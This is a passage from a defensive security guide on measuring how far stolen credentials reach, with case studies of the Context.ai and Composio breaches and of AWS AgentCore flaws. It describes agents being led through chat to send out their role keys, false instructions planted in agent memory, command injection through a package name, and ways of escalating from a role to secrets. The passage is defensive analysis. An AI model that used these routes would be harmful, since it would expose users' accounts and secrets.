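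Changing the default did not convert variables that customers had already saved, so an old key stays readable until someone replaces it. Vercel has also retired the setting that let a team require every new live variable to be unreadable. A developer can now save a password as Config by mistake, so the analyst should search Config values for secrets.

To replace an exposed secret, the customer has to create a new key at the service that issued the old one, save it in Vercel, redeploy the program and cancel the old key. Trend Micro notes that earlier deployments keep the old value until the customer redeploys. Deleting the project from Vercel does not cancel the key.

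### Grants that no inventory of approved software contains

Context.ai blames Vercel's Google settings for letting an employee grant such broad access, while Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai. Both can be right, because Vercel could have required an administrator to approve the application, and Context.ai could have treated its users' tokens as stolen as soon as it found the intruder.

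An inventory of approved applications would have missed this token because nobody had asked for approval. One based on contracts or invoices would have missed it too, since an employee could sign up without the company buying anything. Asking employees which tools they currently use might also have failed after Context.ai shut the product down, because a grant can remain in an account long after its owner stops using the application.

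The better source is the service that issued the tokens. According to Hudson Rock, a Google Workspace administrator can open the "Accessed Apps" list and search for Context.ai's application ID. Vercel warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations, and any of their employers could run this search. The search covers only accounts in the company's Google Workspace, so it would miss a grant from an employee's private Gmail account, even if she had forwarded work documents there.

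A large company may find thousands of grants, and ranking them by scope alone would be misleading. Suppose an intern and a systems administrator both give the same calendar assistant full access to their mail. The scopes are identical, but the administrator can also use their work account to log in to the cloud console and the payroll system. With single sign-on, the analyst must look up what each person can log in to before estimating what the assistant's token can reach.

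For the Vercel employee's grant, a worst-case statement written before the breach could have read:

*With the Google token that Context.ai holds for one employee, whoever controls Context.ai may be able to take over that employee's work and Vercel accounts and copy every customer variable those accounts can decrypt; Vercel might not notice for weeks, and could revoke the token but not cancel the customers' keys.*

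The word "may" covers two uncertainties that Vercel could have checked in advance: whether the token's scopes were enough to take over the Google account, and whether that account was enough to enter Vercel. If either was not enough, the statement would have covered only the mail and files that the token could open.

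## Composio, 2026: one company holding agents' tokens for many services

In May 2026 an attacker broke into Composio, which stores login tokens for other companies' AI agents, and took more than 5,000 connections to users' accounts. Unlike Drift and Context.ai, which held tokens for their own products, Composio holds them for any developer who wants to connect an agent to Gmail, GitHub or Slack without building each login separately. Users may not know that Composio stores their tokens, because they signed up for the developer's product.

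### How the broker works

Suppose a company sells a sales assistant built on Composio. When a user connects her Gmail account, Google issues the tokens to Composio, which stores them and gives the assistant a reference number. To search her mail, the assistant sends Composio that number and the company's Composio API key. Composio attaches the token, sends the request to Gmail and returns the result. In *Always Use Protection*, a page from before the incident, Composio promises that the agent never sees the token.

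Because Composio holds the tokens, a prompt injection in an email cannot make the assistant reveal one, although it can still make the assistant misuse the mailbox. The arrangement also makes the Composio API key very powerful. Each key belongs to one project, according to Composio's own account of its security, *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026), and a project can hold the connections of all the product's users. *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Morag, 2026) counts 1,043 services that Composio can connect to.

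### From a monitoring tool to running code

The bulletin from Composio (2026) describes an attacker who tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated. The attack then had four steps:

1. The attacker gained a foothold in an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported failed connections.
2. Through that tool, the attacker obtained elevated access to the automated systems that repair connections.
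3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Composio runs tools. A tool definition tells the platform what a tool does and how to run it.
4. The attacker ran code of their own choosing in the sandbox.

Composio does not explain how the monitoring tool gave access to the repair systems. If those systems acted on the tool's reports, anyone who could write a report could start a repair, much as the hypothetical agent could approve a deployment by posting in chat.

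The bulletin also does not explain how the attacker got from the sandbox to users' tokens, so an analyst cannot tell which other rule Composio had to remove.

### Emailed sign-in links

Composio reports a second route separately. The attacker compromised the Gmail OAuth tokens of some employees and used them to enter auxiliary systems through magic links, which are sign-in links that a service emails to a user in place of asking for a password. An attacker types the employee's address into the login page, reads the resulting email with the stolen token, and opens the link. This gives another chaining rule:

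- With permission to read a mailbox, one can obtain a login at every service that emails sign-in links to that address.

The rule requires only a read-only token, while a single sign-on takeover requires control of the whole work account. Making the emailed links expire after a few minutes does not help much, because the attacker chooses when to request one. Also requiring a code from the employee's phone does help, as it does with single sign-on. Composio recommends disabling emailed links for auxiliary systems.

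For the invented agent, the company checked that nobody could use the shared mailbox to reset a password. It should also check that no service sends sign-in links there. Searching old mail would miss any account that nobody has signed in to with a link, so the analyst should look up the shared address in each service's list of users.

Outside accounts disagree about whether this route came first. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) writes that it did, and that a stolen Gmail token gave the attacker a sign-in link to the monitoring tool. Help Net Security's commentary on the Vercel and Composio breaches also treats a stolen OAuth token as the entry point. Scalekit, a competitor of Composio, starts its account with the monitoring tool. The bulletin does not connect the two routes, but it mentions that the attacker abused the sign-in links from Composio's staging system. The attacker may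 therefore have been inside already and found the Gmail tokens there.

The order affects which fix would have mattered most. If the Gmail token came first, disabling sign-in links might have prevented the whole breach. If it came later, disabling them would only have limited how far the attacker got.

### What the attacker took

| Credential | Number | What Composio reports |
|---|---:|---|
| GitHub connections | 5,001 | Leaked |
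| Gmail connections | 12 | Leaked |
| Connections to other services | 29 | Leaked; 19 were Composio's own test accounts |
| Composio API keys in a cache | 5,241 | The attacker "likely had access" to the cache |
| Internal GitHub token | 1 | Leaked; it opened the production code |

The internal token may be one of the 5,001. Composio says about 0.3% of its active connections leaked, which implies it had roughly 1.7 million.

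It is less certain that the API keys were compromised than that the connections were. Kapoor writes that the attackers exfiltrated the keys, and he adds them to the GitHub tokens to get the "10,242 doors" of his subtitle, but he later calls the keys "potentially compromised". Scalekit says both the keys and the GitHub tokens came from the cache, but the bulletin places only the keys there. Adding the two numbers is also misleading, because a GitHub token opens one user's account, while an API key may open the accounts of everyone who uses a product.

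Composio has not disclosed what the attacker did with the tokens. Hyperagent, a company whose agents used Composio, reported unusual activity in its Composio account but no confirmed misuse of its customers' tokens (*Composio Security Incident*, 2026).

### Why 0.3% is not the blast radius

The 0.3% figure covers the connections that Composio knows the attacker took. The blast radius includes everything the attacker could have taken with the same access, and two of the credentials in the table could have given access to much more.

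Morag, who works for the security firm Cyera, tested what one Composio API key could do. He gave a test key full access and connected it to a fake user's accounts on Gmail, GitHub and CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. A single read request returned the user's Gmail tokens, GitHub token and CircleCI key. He concludes that the key's blast radius is "the union of every connected scope", which is the composite exposure before any chaining.

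Nobody outside Composio knows how many connections the 5,241 cached keys could use. If each key belonged to a different project with 100 connections, the keys would have reached about 524,000 connections, or 31% of the total. The figure of 100 is invented to illustrate how the keys could matter far more than the leaked connections. According to Morag, new keys have no access by default, so some of the cached keys may have reached nothing.

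The internal token is harder to assess. Composio feared that the attacker would study the production code for weaknesses, so it obfuscated the code (rewrote it to be hard to follow), starting with the login systems, and took its dashboard offline during that first step. It has not said whether the token could also change the code. If it could, and nobody else had to approve a release, the token's reach would have included every connection that Composio could decrypt. Composio checked its published software packages and found that the attacker had not tampered with them, but this does not show what the token permitted.

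The count also depends on how long the attacker had. Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, a little over eight hours. If the attack had gone unnoticed for another day, the attacker might have copied many more tokens with the same access.

The percentage also doesn't measure how much each leaked connection gave access to. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes an unrelated campaign that November, in which an attacker used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open test requests in 61,764 repositories. About one in six of the requests went to a repository that the account did not own. At the same average of about 13 repositories per account, Composio's 5,001 connections would have reached about 64,000 repositories. This is a rough estimate, because the tokens in the two cases may have had different scopes.

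### Many companies' tokens in one place

A broker can concentrate losses without increasing the average. Suppose 1,000 companies each store their own tokens, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. On average, ten companies lose their tokens each year. If they all use one broker with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 companies lose their tokens together, on average once every hundred years.

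A specialist broker may protect tokens better than most of its customers would, but it is also a more valuable target, and the incident does not show which effect is larger. Using a broker does make the worst case worse, because one break-in can now reach all 1,000 companies, and they would all need new tokens in the same week.

A broker can also undo a separation that a company has carefully set up. The invented agent's composite exposure fell to $670,000 when the company required an engineer to approve the agent's code. Suppose the same broker stores both the agent's repository token and the token that a different agent, the engineer's scheduling assistant, uses to access her mailbox. The deployment service requires only an emailed link to sign in.

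Neither agent can release hostile code by itself. Someone who controls the broker has both tokens, so they can write the code, sign in as the engineer and approve it. The composite exposure for the broker is therefore at least 6,150. Studying each agent separately would miss this, so the analysis should include one calculation that starts with everything the company and its employees keep at the broker.

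Composio has since introduced Shared Connections, which lets every agent on a team use the company's apps through a single connection. Unless each agent has its own limits, whoever controls the least protected agent may gain the same access as the others.

### When nobody can cancel the token

According to *Always Use Protection*, users could revoke access "instantly" from Composio's dashboard. After the break-in, revocation was slower and less complete than that.

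Deleting a connection in Composio does not guarantee that the token stops working. It prevents further calls through Composio, but anyone with a copy of the token can still use it directly with Google or GitHub until that provider revokes it. Composio's advice was to "rotate, don't just delete". Composio's *New Endpoint* describes a command that asks the provider to revoke a connection's OAuth tokens. According to O'Leary, as of September, deleting a connection still did not send that request unless the developer asked for it.

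API keys were harder to revoke. If a user had entered her own Telegram key into a product built on Composio, only she could cancel it. Hyperagent told its customers to replace such keys because neither it nor Composio could invalidate them. Composio did revoke keys at a few services that allow it, including Cloudflare and Vercel, and asked more than 50 providers, such as OpenAI and Shopify, to find and revoke exposed credentials themselves.

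Composio also estimated that under 5% of connections could not be revoked. Google, for example, refuses to revoke some tokens for applications that a company's administrator has approved, and tokens for applications whose registration has been deleted or disabled. The tokens still work in both cases. A company responding to a break-in should therefore revoke an application's tokens before deleting its registration. If the 5% refers to all active connections, up to about 84,000 could not be revoked, nearly 17 times the number that leaked.

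Frequent renewal does not solve the problem either, because Microsoft's refresh tokens can keep working after a renewal. This contradicts another Composio article, *Agent credentials at scale* (Choubey, 2026), which argues that a stolen token loses its value because the next refresh makes it invalid.

A company whose product used Composio could have written this worst-case statement before May:

*With the tokens and keys that Composio stores for our product, whoever controls Composio may be able to read and change everything our users have connected; we would learn the full scope only when Composio told us, perhaps two days later, and could not cancel the keys that users had typed in themselves.*

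The two days match what customers experienced. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, but late on 23 May it recommended replacing all API keys and resetting all connected accounts. Hyperagent heard about a small number of GitHub tokens on 21 May, and two days later it heard that other tokens might be exposed as well.

### Time to revocation in the loss estimate

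An estimate that stops at detection assumes that someone can cancel the credential at once. If a credential allows losses at a steady rate r, takes d days to detect and a further v days to revoke, the loss is:

r × (d + v)

The invented agent's payments key allows false refunds of 10 a day, and the finance team would notice within two days, so the loss would be 20. Suppose the company stores this key with a broker that cannot revoke it, and the only employee who manages the payments account is away for three days after the team notices. The loss becomes 10 × (2 + 3) = 50, and the composite exposure rises from 670 to 700. The repository token's loss stays at 300, because an attacker could copy and delete the code within minutes, before anyone revoked the token.

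The few stolen tokens that the broker cannot revoke can account for most of the loss. For example, an attacker might take 1,000 tokens and be able to steal $1,000 a day with each. If the broker revokes 950 of them after three hours but the other 50 keep working for ten days, until their owners act, those 50 account for $500,000 of the roughly $619,000 stolen.

| Tokens | Time before revocation | Loss |
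|---:|---:|---:|
| 950 | 3 hours | $118,750 |
| 50 | 10 days | $500,000 |
| **1,000** | | **$618,750** |

The 50 tokens account for 81% of the loss. Halving the broker's response time would save about $59,000, while getting the owners to act in five days would save $250,000. These figures assume the attacker uses every token equally and doesn't run out of things to steal.

Composio took days to cancel even the credentials it controlled. Hyperagent puts the earliest possible exposure at 06:00 UTC on 21 May, about two hours before the period that Composio told GitHub users to check. Composio's bulletin first mentioned revoking potentially compromised API keys about 56 hours after that earliest exposure time, and the company began deleting all the older keys after 72 hours.

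Part of that delay was a warning period. Deleting an API key immediately stops every product that uses it, and Composio acknowledged that revoking the cached keys might have caused customer outages. Hatz and Hyperagent disabled their Composio connections, and Mintlify, another customer, ended its existing ones. The loss estimate should include this disruption, which affected many more users than the 0.3% whose connections leaked.

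Revoking a token also does not remove access that the attacker created before the revocation. In the November GitHub campaign, the attacker's script added new ways to sign in to victims' cloud accounts, and these kept working after the victims replaced every stolen secret. For a token that can create such access, v ends only when someone finds and removes that access.

### The redesign

O'Leary described Composio's new design in September. Several of its safeguards remove a chaining rule, or add a second condition to it.

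| Safeguard | Rule it removes or restricts | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Storing only hashes of API keys | With access to stored keys, one can obtain working ones | Find a key in a customer's code |
| Withholding tokens from callers | With an API key, one can obtain users' tokens | Make calls through Composio with the key |
| Envelope encryption | With a copy of the token database, one can obtain the tokens | Run code that is allowed to decrypt them |
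| A separate container for each call | With code in one call, one can obtain credentials from others | Misuse the credential for that call |
| Restricting keys to approved addresses | With an API key from anywhere, one can make calls | Send requests from an approved address |

A hash is a value computed from a key that cannot practically be turned back into the key. When a request arrives, Composio hashes the key in it and compares the result with the stored value. If the cache had held only hashes, the May attacker could not have used them to log in. Hashing would not protect copies of keys kept elsewhere, though. Cyera found dozens of keys for Composio and similar services in public files, including a Composio key that a vice president of engineering had published.

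Composio uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts another. It encrypts each project's tokens with a key for that project, and encrypts the project key with a master key in AWS's key-management service. To read the tokens, someone who copies the database also needs permission to use the master key, so the rule is a joint rule. The encryption does not stop an attacker who controls the program that makes the calls, because that program must decrypt a token to use it. This matters because the May attacker ran code in the environment where tools run.

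Withholding tokens mainly makes revocation more effective. In the new design, a developer who needs an unusual Gmail function uses a feature called Proxy Execute to have Composio make the call, and receives only the response. Someone with a stolen API key may still be able to read mail this way, as Morag did when he fetched ten emails in his test. Composio's *Security* says the feature works only for keys on which developers have enabled it. But the thief no longer gets a Gmail token, so cancelling the API key ends their access to the mailbox. When the API returned tokens, the customer also had to revoke each one at Google, GitHub or wherever it came from.

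In a changelog entry of 22 April, a month before the break-in, Composio (2026) announced that it would start withholding tokens for connections that used its own OAuth applications. After the break-in, it extended this to all accounts. Morag published his test in August but didn't say when he ran it. Either he ran it before these changes, or some request could still return tokens after them. An analyst should repeat the test with a disposable account rather than rely on Composio's description or Morag's.

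Customers can also keep the master key in their own cloud account. O'Leary writes that revoking it makes every credential "dead immediately", but this applies only to the encrypted copies. Google will still accept a decrypted token that an attacker has already copied.

O'Leary reports that an outside firm, AppSecure Security, tested the web application and developer interfaces, and that Composio fixed every critical and high-severity finding. An outside test is better evidence than a description of the design, although the results come from Composio.

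By default, Composio keeps the full text of requests and responses for up to a year, so its logs may contain users' emails and any passwords in them, much like the support cases in the Drift theft. A developer can turn this storage off for new calls, but existing records stay until they expire.

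## Cloud roles that can read secret stores

When the invented agent's company first calculated its exposure, the log role had a reach of $5.55 million, of which $5.5 million came from two secrets the company never meant the role to read. It is easy to grant this kind of access by mistake in a cloud account, because several different policies can let a role read a secret. A role that can't read a secret itself may still be able to start a program that can.

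### From a role to a secret

On AWS, each role has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on, and a permissions policy, which lists what they may then do. A program gets from a role to a secret in five steps:

1. The program asks AWS for the role. If it runs on one of AWS's own machines, it usually collects the role's keys from a metadata service, an address that only programs on that machine can reach.
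2. AWS checks the trust policy and issues temporary keys, which often last an hour.
3. The program asks Secrets Manager, AWS's secret store, for a secret by name, and signs the request with the temporary keys.
4. Secrets Manager checks that the role may read that secret, and has AWS's key-management service decrypt it.
5. Secrets Manager returns the secret as readable text.

The time limit applies to the temporary keys, not to the secret. A program that uses those keys to read a database password can still use the password after the keys expire, unless someone changes it.

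Microsoft (2026) examined malicious JavaScript packages whose code could automatically collect AWS keys from the host machine, assume roles, and list and read secrets in at least 16 AWS regions. An analyst who lists only the secrets in the agent's own region may therefore miss some that an attacker would find.

An attacker who can run code on a machine that can request temporary keys may gain access to other services even if the machine stores no credentials. In November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code copied stored secrets and requested new tokens from cloud services. The security firm StepSecurity could not confirm that any service had issued one, but warned that replacing the stored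 secrets would not cancel tokens the attacker had already received.

### A policy for every secret and a policy for one

Suppose the invented agent's company adds a third secret to its store, a read-only key for an outside service that searches its logs. The agent needs this key to investigate faults. An engineer in a hurry might attach this policy to the log role:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
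  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

"Action" names the operation, which here is reading a secret's value, and "Resource" names what the role may use it on. The asterisk covers every secret in the account. A narrower policy differs in one line:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
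    "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:us-east-1:111122223333:secret:log-search-key-??????"
  }]
}
```

The long string contains the region, the account number and the secret's name. AWS adds a hyphen and six random characters to the name of each secret, and each question mark matches one character. If the engineer typed an asterisk instead of the question marks, the policy would also cover a secret created later and named "log-search-key-admin".

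| | Every secret | One named secret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-search key | Readable | Readable |
| Database administrator's password | Readable | Refused |
| Unrestricted payments key | Readable | Refused |
| Secrets with other names, added later | Readable | Refused |
| **Log role's reach** | **5,550** | **50** |

The log-search key doesn't extend the reach because the search service holds the same logs the role can already read. The first policy's reach can grow without anyone editing the policy. For example, if a colleague later stores the company's GitHub administrator token in the secret store, the log role can read that too.

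### Other policies that decide the answer

A role's access to a secret depends on the role's own policy and on any resource policy attached to the secret. A resource policy lists who may use the secret. Within one AWS account, permission in either policy is normally enough, so a role may be able to read a secret even if its own policy contains nothing about secrets. A denial in either policy overrides any permission.

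Encryption can add another condition. By default, Secrets Manager encrypts secrets with a key that AWS manages, and anyone in the account who may read the secret may use that key through Secrets Manager. A company can choose its own encryption key instead, and a role then also needs permission to decrypt with it. This makes access to the secret a joint rule:

- With permission to read a secret and permission to use its encryption key, one can obtain the secret.

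The common cases within one account are:

| Role's policy | Secret's resource policy | Encryption key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows reading | None | AWS's default | Readable |
| Does not mention secrets | Allows this role | AWS's default | Readable |
| Allows reading | None | Company's own, closed to this role | Refused |
| Allows reading | Refuses this role | Either | Refused |

A role in a different account can read a secret only if the role's policy and the secret's policy both allow it. The secret must also be encrypted with the company's own key, and that key's policy must allow the role to use it, because AWS's default key does not work across accounts. Organisation-wide limits can also block a role that would otherwise have access.

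Because access depends on so many conditions, the analyst should test it by using the agent's role to request a dummy secret that has the same encryption key and resource policy as a real one. Requesting a real secret could leave a copy in the agent's context or in a log.

The analyst should also check who can change these settings. In May, Microsoft (2026) disclosed an attack on a company's cloud systems by a group it calls Storm-2949. According to @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026), a Japanese account of Microsoft's findings, the attackers first failed to break into the company's main web application. They then used one of their hijacked accounts, the owner of a vault in Azure Key Vault, to change the vault's access settings, and copied many secrets, including database connection details. Microsoft believes they used those secrets to get into the web application.

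### Reaching a stronger role

A role that cannot read secrets may still give access to one that can, most simply by being allowed to assume it directly. If both roles are in the same account and the second role's trust policy names the first, that policy may be the only place the permission appears. An analyst who reads only the policies attached to the agent's role would miss it, so the analyst should also search every trust policy in the account for entries that name the agent's role or are broad enough to include it.

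Another route is to start a new program under a stronger role. AWS can run a small program, called a function, whenever something requests it, and each function runs under a role. Someone who creates a function needs a separate permission, called PassRole, to attach a role to it. Together these permissions make a joint rule:

- With permission to create and run functions and permission to pass a stronger role to them, one can obtain every secret that role can read.

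The same applies to starting a virtual machine under a stronger role. A PassRole permission that covers all roles is dangerous for the same reason as a wildcard in a secrets policy. If the permission covers only the one role that the agent's functions need, the rule no longer applies.

An existing function is easier to overlook. It already has a role, so the agent can change its code without the PassRole permission, and a search for that permission will not find this route. Kohler's example of the automated build program worked this way. The analyst should list every function whose code the agent can change, and assume the agent can use each function's role. The list should also include machines on which the agent can run commands.

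For the invented agent, suppose an engineer lets the log role update a function that deletes old test data every night. The function runs under a role that can read the database administrator's password. The agent could replace the function's code with code that sends the password out on the next nightly run, even though the log role's own policy doesn't mention secrets. An attacker could then copy and delete the customer database, so the composite exposure would rise from 670 to 5,670.

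### Five minutes from GitHub to Key Vault

In November 2026, Microsoft reported a five-minute theft from Azure Key Vault that began with an AI agent searching GitHub for leaked secrets. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed the theft to agentic software in general and did not name ARTEX, a program for testing companies' defences that several hacking groups have adopted. Press accounts often connect the theft with ARTEX, and Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes it in the middle of its account of ARTEX attacks. It is therefore safer to treat the theft's speed as evidence about AI agents in general than about ARTEX.

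ARTEX shows how such an agent can work. An operator sets a goal, and one agent divides it into milestones. A planning agent reads a graph of the systems and weaknesses found so far and gives short tasks to worker agents. The workers carry out the tasks with ordinary hacking tools and add their findings to the graph, which prompts the planner to read it again. This is close to the calculation an analyst uses to find composite exposure, except that ARTEX tries each step instead of assuming it works.

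The agent in Microsoft's case was looking for client secrets, which work as passwords for applications registered with Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Anyone with the secret and two identifying numbers, which often appear in the same file, can sign in as the application. CYPFER's *A Quiet Shift in How Access Is Leaked* notes that the attacker then has all the application's permissions. Deleting the secret from the latest version of the file does not help, because GitHub keeps earlier versions.

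Entra ID represents the application in a company's account as a service principal, which serves much the same purpose as an AWS role. Signing in as one does not automatically open a vault, so somebody must have given the application access to Key Vault beforehand. The chain had two rules:

- With the client secret, one can sign in as the application.
- With the application's access, one can obtain the secrets in the vault.

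A company could have broken the second rule even if it never found the leak.

### What the speed means for human response

The five-minute figure comes from one case, and Microsoft had reason to highlight a striking one. Other attacks have taken longer. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes an FBI warning of 13 November about ARTEX, in which some attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions a case at the security firm Barracuda in which an attacker started with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected the attack.

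An analyst should still plan for the fast case, because reading a secret takes only one request. Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as the invented agent's log role reads its first secret, and an engineer disables the role fifteen minutes later. That would be quick in most companies, but an attacker could copy both original secrets in seconds. The worst-case statement should therefore assume that the attacker copies every secret the role can read.

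An automatic response would be faster than a person, and these tools are easy to notice. Help Net Security reports that ARTEX does not hide its bursts of requests by default, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found the same is generally true of such tools. But an automatic block protects only the secrets an attacker could not have taken before it took effect, so a rule that blocks a role after 20 unusual requests would not protect a store with two secrets.

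People can still limit the damage after a password is stolen. If copying the whole customer database takes two hours, an engineer who changes the password and disconnects the attacker after 30 minutes may keep about three quarters of the records from being copied. Deleting the database might take only a few seconds, so the same response would be too late to prevent it. The analyst should estimate the time for each harmful outcome separately.

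Protections that operate before anyone notices an attack have a better record when the attack is fast. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack in which a group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 used two stolen service principals. In about seven minutes, the group used one of them to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, and it destroyed most of the accounts it targeted. Some of the operations were blocked by Azure's deletion protection and by resource locks, which prevent something from being deleted until someone removes the lock.

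The attackers also failed to delete SQL databases, because they sent the requests in a format version that Azure no longer supported. An analyst cannot count this failure as a limit on the blast radius, since the next attacker may use a supported version. The locks are a limit as long as the agent's identity cannot remove them.

Human approval can also work against an attack this fast if the service waits for it. If an engineer had to release the hypothetical company's secrets in person, none would leave the store until she did.

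Attackers can also use one credential in many places before anyone responds. In October, the group Storm-0940 stole credentials for several applications belonging to ConnectWise, whose software many companies use to manage their systems. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's AI agents used four of those credentials to sign in to customers' accounts more than 200 times in under four minutes. If each customer had relied on its own staff to notice, the attackers could have finished signing in everywhere before any customer responded.

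### AgentCore: a package name that exposed a role's keys

On 28 September 2026 BeyondTrust, which sells access-control software, published a test of Code Interpreter in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents. Code Interpreter is an isolated environment in which an agent runs code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. A company can attach a role to this environment so that the code can use other AWS services.

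Agents sometimes need extra Python packages for their code, and AWS supplied a helper program to install them. The helper put the package's name into a command without properly checking the name. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia, a BeyondTrust researcher, wrote names that passed the check but also contained a command of his own. The environment ran his command, which could collect the attached role's temporary keys.

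AWS tightened the check in April, but Garcia found a way around the new version, and AWS fixed that bypass in July. An analyst who marked the problem as solved in April would have been wrong for about three months. A narrow policy on the role would have limited the damage whichever names the helper accepted.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* lists three conditions for exposure. The attacker had to influence the package name, and the customer had to use a vulnerable version of the helper and have attached a role. An attacker might influence the name without access to the agent's chat, through a file in a public code repository that the agent reads. The isolation around the environment worked as designed but did not protect the role's keys, because they were available inside it.

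AWS rated both flaws 7.3 out of 10 for severity on one version of a standard scale. That score doesn't account for the role each customer has attached, so the same flaw could expose every stored secret at one company and nothing at a company that had attached no role. Each customer has to work out what its own role would expose.

AWS's advice also addressed the flaw rather than the role. Its bulletin on the second flaw recommended upgrading, and told customers who couldn't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the helper. BeyondTrust recommended attaching no role when the code doesn't need access to AWS, and a narrow role when it does.

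### What the attached roles permitted

The September research shows how an attacker could get a role's keys, but what the attacker could then access depends on the permissions the customer gives the role. Two other tests of AgentCore better show what those permissions can include. In March, BeyondTrust (2026) found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every file in the account's main storage service, use all of the account's DynamoDB databases, and read every secret in Secrets Manager.

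BeyondTrust also found a reason why broad roles get assigned to the wrong component. Several parts of AgentCore, including Code Interpreter and a gateway that connects agents to other services, identify themselves to AWS by the same name, so a trust policy that accepts this name lets any of them take on the role. The gateway may need stored keys, but Code Interpreter usually does not. If an administrator reuses the gateway's role for Code Interpreter, code written by a model gains access to secrets that only the gateway needed.

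Another security firm, Zenity, published its own test on 8 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, explains that Zenity's researchers built a simple agent and, through chat alone, got it to send them its role's temporary keys. The keys also worked outside AWS's platform. The role that AWS attached by default covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region:

| What the default role permitted | What the researchers could reach |
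|---|---|
| Downloading agents' program files | Source code, and any secrets left in it |
| Calling other agents | Internal agents never meant for the public |
| Reading and changing agents' memory | Private conversations and lasting false instructions |
| Reading secrets | Keys for outside services |

An attacker can also reach a stronger role by calling other agents. An internal agent acts under its own role, so an attacker who can give it instructions may be able to use permissions that the first agent lacks. The false instructions also remain in memory after the stolen keys expire, so short-lived keys offer less protection than they seem to.

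Zenity reported the broad role in January 2026. It found the role unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September AWS had removed the role's access to Secrets Manager and to other agents' conversations. An AWS spokesperson nevertheless said the research showed "expected and documented behavior". A customer who kept the default still had an agent that could read secrets, even if the platform behaved as documented. New defaults may not change roles that customers have already created, so the analyst should check those directly.

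None of these tests measures how often real agents are exposed, because the researchers chose the agents and set up the conditions. In its March test, BeyondTrust also supplied the "sensitive" files, which included fake payment keys. A survey of real accounts would be needed to count how many customers attached a broad role, and how many of those let strangers influence the agent.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety. BeyondTrust noted that an attacker using a role's keys could look like a legitimate application in AWS's logs. For a customer that used the toolkit's default role with Code Interpreter, a cautious worst-case statement would have been:

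*With the role attached to Code Interpreter, whoever controls the code it runs can read every secret in the account within minutes; we might not notice for weeks, and could replace the secrets but not recall anything they had opened.*

### Auditing each role

An audit begins with every role the agent can use: the one attached to it, any it can assume, and the roles of any functions, machines or other agents it can control. For each role, the analyst lists the secrets it can read in every region, taking into account resource policies and access to encryption keys. The analyst then records the systems and data each secret gives access to, because most of the loss occurs through that access.

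For the invented agent, the list would look like this if the company had allowed the agent to change the nightly function:

| Role | How the agent can use it | Secrets it can read | What they open | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Log role | Attached to the agent | Log-search key | The same logs, held by the search company | 0 |
| Nightly function's role | By changing the function's code | Database administrator's password | Customer database and backups | 5,000 |
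| Deployment role | Only if an engineer approves the agent's code | Database password and unrestricted payments key | Customer database, backups and payments account | 5,500 |

The last two losses overlap, so the analyst should not add them together. The table also shows that removing the permission to change the nightly function is the priority. That would bring the composite exposure back to 670, while narrowing the log role's secrets policy further would not reduce the exposure.

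To record what a secret opens, the analyst has to check the service that accepts it. AWS can list the payments key's name and the roles that can read it, but only the payment company's settings show whether the key has a refund limit. If a secret opens another store of credentials, such as a GitHub account with its own secrets, the analyst adds those credentials too.

Detection time also depends on where a secret is used. AWS's logs can show that a role read the payments key, but they don't record refunds that someone later makes with it from another computer. The finance team might take two days to notice those refunds, so the estimate of payments losses should cover two days, even if an AWS alarm sounds within a minute.

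Giving each agent its own role makes the audit easier, because each role's list of readable secrets then applies to only one agent. At its 2026 conference, AWS announced a service that gives every agent, and every agent it starts, its own identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Separate identities help a company trace an action to the agent responsible, but they reduce the blast radius only if the company also gives them narrower policies, since ten agents with separate identities can still all have permission to read every secret.

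Most stores also contain secrets that nobody recognises. The analyst cannot put an upper limit on what an unknown key opens until someone identifies the service that issued it, and until then should mark the role's reach as unknown rather than leave the key out. If no program has read an unknown key for a year, the company may be able to remove it, but should cancel it at the issuing service before deleting the stored copy.

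## Administrator tokens and permissions that create more permissions

Read access to a secret store exposes credentials that already exist, while an administrator's token may let its holder create new ones, such as a login for another employee's account or a key for an application. To estimate the token's reach, an analyst has to find out how many accounts it covers and what new access its holder could create.

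### One mailbox or a thousand

Microsoft's cloud services have two kinds of permission for applications, including agents. With a delegated permission, the application acts for a signed-in user and, according to Microsoft, can open only what that user can open. With an application permission, it acts under its own identity, with no user signed in, and can reach all the data the permission covers.

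A delegated permission and an application permission can share a name. An agent with the delegated permission Mail.Read can read one user's mail, while the application version lets it read every user's mail, according to the security firm Push Security. In an organisation of 1,000 people, a worst-case statement that mentions only "Mail.Read" could therefore misstate the number of people whose mail is exposed by a factor of 1,000.

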